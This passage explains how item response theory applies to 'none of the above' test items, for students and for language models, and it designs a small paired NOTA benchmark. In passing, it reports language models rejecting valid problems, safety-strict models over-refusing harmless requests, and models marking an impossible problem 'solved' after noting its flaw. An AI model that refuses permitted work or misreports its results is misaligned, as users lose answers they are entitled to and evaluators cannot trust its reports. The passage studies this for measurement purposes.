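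$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_k\theta+\gamma_k) + w_k\exp(\alpha_0\theta+\gamma_0)}{\sum_{h=0}^{m}\exp(\alpha_h\theta+\gamma_h)}$$

*Microstate Response Model* (2026) traces this family of "don't know" models back to Samejima in 1979.

The next table shows both models applied to the potassium question, with NOTA as the key and using invented values. P has a slope of −1.0 and an intercept of 0.4, Kr has −0.6 and −0.2, Po has 0.1 and 0.3, and NOTA has 1.5 and −0.5. The hidden category has a slope of −2 and an intercept of −1, and its members choose each symbol 30% of the time and NOTA 10% of the time.

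| Model | Option | θ = −4 | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal response | P | 89% | 74% | 35% | 1% |
| | Kr | 10% | 18% | 19% | 2% |
| | Po | 1% | 7% | 32% | 12% |
| | **NOTA** | 0% | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| Multiple-choice | P | 35% | 49% | 35% | 1% |
| | Kr | 28% | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| | Po | 28% | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| | **NOTA** | 9% | 6% | 14% | 85% |

The two models make similar predictions for able test-takers but different ones for the weakest. For rejection items, the main advantage of the multiple-choice model is that it estimates from the data how often people who don't know the answer choose NOTA, instead of assuming that a quarter of them do. But it still assumes that, on any given item, this share is the same for everyone who doesn't know the answer.

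### How much NOTA adds to difficulty

A tester may care less about individual items than about what NOTA does to items in general. The linear logistic test model is a Rasch model that builds each difficulty out of parts:

$$b_i = \beta_{s(i)} + \eta_K K_i + \eta_D D_i$$

Here β is the difficulty of the stem, K is 1 if NOTA is the key, D is 1 if NOTA is a distractor, and K and D are otherwise 0. The 2026 experiment on students in Madrid used this model to estimate the two added difficulties. The model suits small samples because it has only two parameters for NOTA, however many items the test has.

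The model assumes that "none of the above" (NOTA) adds the same amount of difficulty to every stem and for every person. It averages over people who avoid NOTA and people who favour it, so it can't separate these habits from real difficulty.

### Subject knowledge and recognising that nothing fits

To separate them, each test-taker needs more than one number. Let θ be subject knowledge, φ the ability to recognise that nothing fits, and ω a general readiness to reject. For test-taker j, a simple model sets the log-odds of success, log(P/(1 − P)), as follows:

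$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary item:}\quad & \theta_j - b_i\\
\text{NOTA as distractor:}\quad & \theta_j - b_i - \omega_j\\
\text{NOTA as key:}\quad & \theta_j - b_i + \varphi_j + \omega_j
\end{aligned}$$

Readiness helps on one kind of item and hurts on another, as shifting the criterion does in signal detection theory. The ability φ is a person's gain on NOTA-keyed items that comes without a loss on valid ones. A test needs all three kinds of item to estimate all three numbers. The table shows three people with θ = 1 on items with b = 0.

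| Test-taker | Ordinary | NOTA as distractor | NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0, ω = 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Ready to reject (ω = 1) | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Good at recognising (φ = 1) | 73% | 73% | 88% |

Because this model adds the two abilities, a high φ can make up for knowing no chemistry, which seems unrealistic. A stricter version multiplies two probabilities, F(θ − b) and F(φ − δ), so both have to be high for the product to be high. Here δ is how hard it is to notice that the answer is missing.

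The two versions differ most on questions that a test-taker can't solve, where the stricter one predicts almost no rejections. Going by Kim and Jung's figures, GPT-4.1-nano abstained on about 55% of the questions it had reliably solved and about 35% of the others, a much smaller drop than the stricter version predicts. But the model could reject a question only by replying ABSTAIN, which could also express doubt, so the result doesn't rule out the stricter version.

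Evidence for a separate ability would come from variation in responses that subject knowledge doesn't explain. A residual is a response (1 or 0) minus the probability of a 1 predicted by a one-ability model. Yen's Q3 statistic is the correlation between the residuals on two items. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) uses it to check for relationships between items that the model leaves unexplained.

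| Explanation | Q3 between two NOTA-keyed items | Q3 between a NOTA-keyed item and one with NOTA as a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge only | About zero | About zero |
| Recognising that nothing fits | Positive | About zero |
| Readiness to reject | Positive | Negative |

Any sample contains some correlation by chance, so the tester needs a baseline. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) simulates data with no leftover dependence and flags only values beyond the 95th percentile of the simulations.

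Language models' refusals closely parallel the third row of the table. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Models that scored higher on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Models' truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strict they were about refusing.

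A habit unrelated to rejection can also be mistaken for a second ability. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 language models 500 MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than one ability would predict. When Ali rotated the options, the questions in the largest group changed with the letter of the correct answer. This group depended heavily on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. If NOTA is always the last option, a preference for that position could create a similar group among items whose correct answer is NOTA.

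NOTA-keyed items may also cluster together because they are all hard, since right-or-wrong answers correlate more strongly between items of similar difficulty. Ali allowed for this by simulating test-takers with a single skill. In other simulations, with only 24 models, the test detected a second skill as strong as the first more than 90% of the time, but detected a second skill half as strong only about a fifth of the time.

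### Why a matched pair is worth less than two items

IRT models normally assume local independence, meaning that once we know someone's ability, their answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. Matched pairs break this assumption. A weak student who happens to know the symbol for potassium will probably get both versions right, and a strong student who is sure that it's P will get both wrong.

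Let ρ be the correlation between the residuals on the two versions. For estimating ability, n pairs are then worth about

$$\frac{2n}{1+\rho}$$

independent items. With ρ = 0.5, 100 pairs are worth about 133 items, so an analysis that treats them as 200 will overstate its precision. The same correlation makes it easier to compare the two versions, because what someone happens to know about potassium largely cancels out. The variance of the difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ.

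Dependence between the two versions in a pair is usually modelled with a testlet effect, an extra term for each test-taker on each pair, which raises or lowers the chance of success on both versions. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits a Rasch model with such effects to language models that mark students' answers. But a shared term can't describe the student who believes that the symbol is Pm, because this student gets one version right and the other wrong. Treating each pair as one item with four outcomes (both right, only the first, only the second, neither) allows for dependence in either direction.

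A student can answer only one version of each pair. A language model can answer both without remembering the first, but gaps in its knowledge still affect both answers.

### Eight questions in an English reading test

In *Effectiveness of Options in Multiple-choice Items*, Nejati and Morady (2015) fitted the three-parameter model to the reading test mentioned earlier. The 142 high-school students first took a form without NOTA, then one that offered it on only eight of its 32 questions. The table gives the averages for those eight questions.

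| | Without NOTA | With NOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, b | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination, a | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| Guessing floor, c | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reliability of the whole test | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Nejati and Morady conclude that NOTA made the questions easier and increased guessing. Their figures contradict the claim about guessing, since the guessing floor fell slightly on average and rose on only three of the eight questions. They base that claim partly on the shape of the curves showing how precisely each form measured ability, which is much less direct evidence than the floor.

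The fall in difficulty is also doubtful, because two questions account for about 63% of it. The difficulty of one dropped from 1.72 to −0.52. For the other, the estimates of a, b and c with NOTA are exactly 1, 0 and 0.2, all with standard errors of zero. These look like starting values that the software never updated. That question was also the only one that failed the test of fit.

Practice remains a serious problem because both forms used the same passages and question stems. If the 24 questions without NOTA had also become easier, practice would be the likely reason, but the paper gives difficulties only for the other eight. Its tables also don't separate questions where NOTA is the key from those where it is a distractor. The sample of 142 students is very small for estimating three parameters per question, given the convergence failures with 1,593.

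### Are the gains from option-level models real?

Option-level models estimate even more numbers, so they need to offer something in return. What they promise is precision, which IRT expresses as information. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is

$$I(\theta) = a^2P(1-P)$$

and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Knowing which wrong option someone chose should add to that total.

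In *Multiple-Choice Tests*, García-Pérez (2014) compared the nominal response, multiple-choice and three-parameter models on real test data. The two option-level models appeared to give more information, but closer inspection and two simulation studies indicated that the gain was an artifact. García-Pérez concludes that the nominal response model is structurally unsuited to multiple-choice items. The multiple-choice model outperforms the three-parameter model only when a distractor's popularity rises and then falls with ability, as P's does in the invented example. This pattern is rare in real data.

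Calculating information from a fitted model as though the model were true can produce an artifact. In Bock's model, the weakest test-takers converge on one distractor. If they guess instead, choosing that distractor is less informative about ability than the model implies.

The objection is relevant to the largest recent claim for option-level models. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of Bock's model to 189 language models and 31,554 items, and report that taking account of which distractor a model chose doubles the information per item. They calculated this from the fitted curves, and García-Pérez distrusts figures of that kind.

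As a check that doesn't depend on the curves, Fei and colleagues compared each method's ranking of 48 of the language models with one based on people's votes between chatbot replies. Plain accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.866 with the votes. Bock's original model did worse, at 0.831 when fitted to the models' choices and 0.766 when fitted to their probabilities. The new version, which adds terms for each language model's confidence, preferred answer slots and way of guessing on hard items, reached 0.920. Distractors therefore seem useful only when the statistical model also describes the test-takers' habits.

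If rejection items always put "none of the above" (NOTA) in the last slot, the extra term for slot preference will absorb any test-taker's readiness to reject.

### Language models as test-takers

IRT usually relies on thousands of people answering a few dozen items, but evaluators often have tens of thousands of items and at most a few hundred language models. Asking one model the same question 100 times doesn't help much, because repetition measures that model more accurately but adds no new test-takers (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*). In their simulations, the error in the item estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

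Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how unstable estimates of item discrimination can be with 192 language models. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, and checked those items in the other. On two benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

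Many language models also tend to make the same errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that the errors of 17 vision-language models varied about as much as those of three independent models. Models were more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.67) than across families (0.53). But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference by family on estimation problems, where all the models tended to make the same errors.

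Measuring the overlap is therefore safer than inferring it from the developers' names. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. In Ali's data, the little evidence of a second skill that remained after rotation disappeared when the analysis included only one model from each group of close relatives.

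No selection rule can make the models a random sample, because there is no settled population to draw from. An ability of zero usually means the average of whichever models the evaluator included, so adding ten stronger models makes every item look easier. Evaluators can't wait for a fixed scale either, because new models keep arriving.

 An evaluator can at least list the models and refit the analysis with one family left out at a time.

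Language models' answering habits can be strong enough to change their rankings. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items. They gave each model a separate effect for each right answer, such as "Yes", "No" or "A". Two models' totals differed by only 14 items, but removing these effects from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. NOTA could be added as another category, but its effect would combine φ and ω because the data record only whether each answer was right.

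IRT can also help find faulty keys. Land and Bikel gave each item a ceiling as well as a floor, and flagged items on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to have a wrong key. On a NOTA-keyed item, the same pattern could mean that a listed option is right or that strong models are more prone to pick a listed option when none is right, so someone has to read the flagged items.

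### When to count instead

If every test-taker answers every item, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their number of right answers. Fei and colleagues found that Rasch abilities and plain accuracy had the same correlation with people's votes, 0.866. The two-parameter model can rank test-takers with equal scores differently because it gives more weight to items that discriminate well, but those weights are unreliable when there are few test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used IRT to predict the accuracy of language models left out of the fitting. The Rasch predictions remained accurate, while the two- and three-parameter models consistently predicted too high an accuracy on MMLU.

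Using IRT to choose a shorter test has similar limits. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that its method, based on random subsets, beat methods that learn which items to keep, when only five language models were available to build the short test. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a random selection of about 500 MMLU items distinguished models as well as a carefully chosen one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that choosing items to suit each model worked well for tests of about ten items, but by 50 items random selection was at least as good on five of their eight benchmarks.

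Hit rates, false-rejection rates and pair-level scores are a better choice than IRT when a few dozen language models all take the same matched pairs. They need no assumptions about a population, and anyone can check them. IRT is more useful when test-takers answer different items, as students do when an exam has several forms, because it can put their results on one scale. Students are also the best group for testing the two-ability model, because they are far more numerous than language models and much more varied.

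## A small test built from start to finish

This small test of two language models combines the controls from the earlier sections. It uses 260 matched pairs, half on facts and half on arithmetic, and every pair follows the pattern of the two questions below.

### Every version of two questions

In the table, "None" stands for the option "None of the other options is correct".

| Version | Factual question | Arithmetic question | Credited reply |
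|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What is the chemical symbol for potassium? | What is 59 + 63? | K; 122 |
| Right option present, order 1 | P, Kr, None, K | 112, 123, None, 122 | K; 122 |
| Order 2 | Kr, K, P, None | 123, 122, 112, None | K; 122 |
| Order 3 | K, None, Kr, P | 122, None, 123, 112 | K; 122 |
| Order 4 | None, P, K, Kr | None, 112, 122, 123 | K; 122 |
| Right option missing, order 1 | P, Kr, None, Po | 112, 123, None, 132 | None |
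| Order 2 | Kr, Po, P, None | 123, 132, 112, None | None |
| Order 3 | Po, None, Kr, P | 132, None, 123, 112 | None |
| Order 4 | None, P, Po, Kr | None, 112, 132, 123 | None |
| True premise, no options | Why is the symbol for potassium K? | Since 59 + 63 is 122, how much more makes 200? | From *kalium*, its Latin name; 78 |
| False premise, no options | Why is the symbol for potassium P? | Since 59 + 63 is 132, how much more makes 200? | The symbol is K; the sum is 122 |

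NOTA is wrong in the first four lists and correct in the other four. The wrong sums come from ordinary mistakes. Forgetting to carry the ten gives 112, carrying it twice gives 132, and adding one too many gives 123. Both versions contain two numbers ending in 2, so test-takers can't tell the versions apart by the last digits.

The model gets each version in a separate conversation. The open question tests whether it can answer without a list of options. The model also gets one list of options from each version, with the question hidden, to show how much the options reveal on their own.

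Two people separately check each factual key, and a program compares each sum with every option. The valid versions need checking too. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes 800 pairs built from SQuAD 2.0. An early check on those pairs could pass a shortened paragraph that had lost its answer if the answer's words also appeared elsewhere in the paragraph.

The false-premise sum needs its own marking rule because a model may reply "78", using the correct sum without mentioning the mistake. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found a similar problem using 30 pairs of mechanics questions, with one solvable and one impossible version in each pair. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still marked the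 original "solved". As with listed options, the marker records the answer and any objection separately.

### Share, instruction and scoring

The multiple-choice questions come in pairs, one with a valid answer and one without. Every prompt includes the same instruction: "Choose the correct option. The right answer may be missing from the list. If you do not know, reply 'I don't know'." The second sentence makes clear that the model may reject every option. Running the pairs again without that sentence shows how often a model notices unprompted that no option is correct.

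The evaluator has to settle this wording before the first run, because small changes can greatly alter the result. When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Claude Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of 30 impossible problems to rejecting all 30. But the same change reduced the number of valid problems Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved from 29 to 25.

A right reply, including a correct rejection, earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0, so that rejecting everything averages zero. A harsher penalty can lead models to reject valid items. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, told models that a wrong answer would lose 9 points. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible spinning-disk problems, up from 5, with no false rejections, but Haiku 5.5 rejected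 16 of 20 valid beam problems.

The main result is the pair-level score, and an unfinished or unreadable reply fails the pair. Setting a limit on false rejections in advance is also worthwhile. In one experiment, Yang and Wang allowed at most one per 20 valid problems, which would be 13 here.

### How many pairs

Suppose that one model passes 70% of the pairs and the other 60%. McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that one model passes and the other fails, and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed. At the usual settings it becomes

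$$N = 7.85\times\frac{\sigma_D^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here p_A and p_B are the two pass rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' successes. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It is roughly the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the points on the normal curve for those two choices. With ρ assumed to be 0.3, the variance σ_D² is 0.21 + 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.315, and

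$$N = \frac{7.85\times 0.315}{0.10^2} \approx 248$$

The correlation between the two models' results is the weakest assumption. The test needs 354 pairs if the models succeed and fail independently, but only 71 if the stronger model passes every pair the weaker one does. A small pilot would narrow this range.

Kotawala also warns that some common power calculators give the sample size for two separate groups, and that a user who multiplies that by 1 − ρ gets about half the right number, which here would be 125.

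Planning for 260 pairs leaves a little room for unreadable replies and for any extra pairs the statistical test needs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half its usual weight and needs at most about three more pairs than the standard formula gives. Since Kim and Jung's screening removed 10% to 15% of their questions, the test's author should draft about 300 pairs.

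These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the 260 came from 26 templates with ten pairs each, and the differences between the models were correlated at 0.1 within a template, the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 470. Yang and Wang's 30 pairs came from only five designs. Even if the newer model does better on all five, an exact two-sided test of the designs can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

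The two halves of the test are also too small to compare models on facts and arithmetic separately, unless the gap is large. With 130 pairs and the same variance, each half would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

### Counting repeated runs

Four orders of 260 pairs give 1,040 results per model, but there are still only 260 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging a model's K results on each question and calculating the error from those averages. The sample size becomes

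$$n = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² measures how much the underlying gap between the models varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's result varies when it repeats a question. Only the last two shrink with repetition.

Suppose that the variance of 0.315 consists of 0.115 from the questions and 0.10 from each model's variation between runs, an invented split. Four runs would then reduce the required number of pairs from 248 to 130, but more runs could not bring it below 91. Nobody knows the real split before the first run, so the plan keeps all 260 pairs. With 260 pairs, four runs and the invented split, the 95% margin on the difference is ±4.9 points. Treating the 1,040 results as independent would give ±3.4, which is too narrow.

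*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a real example of how much this matters. Its experiment produced 468 paired results per model from only 36 programming tasks. Those results carried as much information as about 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome.

The averages are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The evaluator can subtract one model's average from the other's on each question and calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the mean difference. Software such as *evalci* (2026) computes an equivalent interval by resampling whole questions with all their repeats. McNemar's test is still suitable if the evaluator uses only one order per question, chosen in advance.

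When a model gives identical answers to a repeated prompt, *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses different wordings and option orders as the repeats. Lowering a model's temperature to make its answers steadier is a poor substitute, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions.

Spreading the runs over several days also helps. In Yang and Wang's paired test, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a fourth that began about a day later. The first three runs alone would have made the model look much more consistent. The company may have changed the model before the fourth run, or three runs may have been too few to show how much its results vary.

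### Two models with the same rejection rate

All the figures in this table are invented. They come from one order per pair, and the remaining multiple-choice replies were "I don't know".

| Invented results for 260 pairs | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Open question: right answer | 92% | 90% |
| Right option missing: chose NOTA | 80% | 80% |
| Right option missing: chose a wrong option | 16% | 18% |
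| Right option present: chose it | 90% | 26% |
| Right option present: chose NOTA | 5% | 72% |
| Right option present: chose a wrong option | 3% | 1% |
| Both versions right | 73% | 20% |
| Average points per question | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Question hidden, right option missing: chose NOTA | 30% | 78% |
| Question hidden, right option present: chose NOTA | 28% | 70% |
| False premise: challenged it | 60% | 75% |
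| True premise: challenged it | 4% | 70% |

On the questions with no valid answer, the models are almost indistinguishable. Both reject 80%, and they average 0.64 and 0.62 points.

When the right option is restored, X's rejection rate falls to 5%, while Y's falls only to 72%. The two rates give a d′ of 2.49 for X and 0.26 for Y. Ignorance can't explain Y's false rejections, because Y answered 90% of the open questions correctly.

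Y rejects slightly more often when the right option is missing. In 58 pairs it rejected only the version without a right answer, and in 37 only the version with one. The difference is statistically significant, with a z of 2.2 from McNemar's test, which can compare one model's replies to the two versions just as it compares two models. But Y shows the same eight-point difference when the question is hidden, so clues in the options could account for all of it. X's difference is two points with the question hidden and 75 points with it visible, so the results show recognition of missing answers only for X.

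X still makes mistakes that ignorance doesn't explain. It chose a wrong option on 16% of the questions with no valid answer, but failed only 8% of the open questions. So at least half of those wrong choices were on questions it had answered correctly without options.

On false premises alone, Y looks like the better model, with 75% against 60%. It also challenges 70% of the true ones.

Real models can differ in much the same way. In Yang and Wang's study of mechanical limits, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna each rejected 19 of 20 beams with an impossible load. Of 38 valid beam and disk problems, Sol rejected none and Luna rejected 18. How readily Luna rejected problems evidently depended on the task. In a later experiment, it rejected 10 to 13 of 20 valid disks whenever it had to give a full solution, but none when it only had to say whether the disk could reach the stated speed.

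### What to publish

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. It proposes that authors publish a completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item they skip. For this test, the appendix should contain:

- all versions of every question, who checked the keys, how often the checkers agreed, and the results before and after exclusions;
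- the exact prompts, model versions, settings and dates;
- the rule or program that turns a reply into a score, and the full replies, so that others can score them differently, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends;
- the number of replies of each kind for each version and order, including unfinished ones;
- hit and false-rejection rates, d′ and pair-level scores, with the number of questions and runs and the confidence level of each interval, much as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, requires;
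- the results with the question hidden, without the warning, and with a second wording of NOTA;
- each model's result on every question, so that others can repeat the paired comparison;
- the sample-size assumptions, the main comparison and the limit on false rejections, with proof that they predate the first run.

Counts of "None of the above" and "I don't know" need separate columns because a combined abstention rate can hide differences between them. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that Jev, the system it tested, chose "None of the above" on 53.9% of the questions where that was the correct answer, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 10.5% of the questions where that was correct.

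If the questions are published, later models may train on them. Yang and Wang plan to release their pairs with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps to reveal whether a model has trained on the files. They also keep a private set made by the same generators. Whoever builds the small test could also hold back some of the 300 drafted pairs, as long as the public set still has the planned 260.
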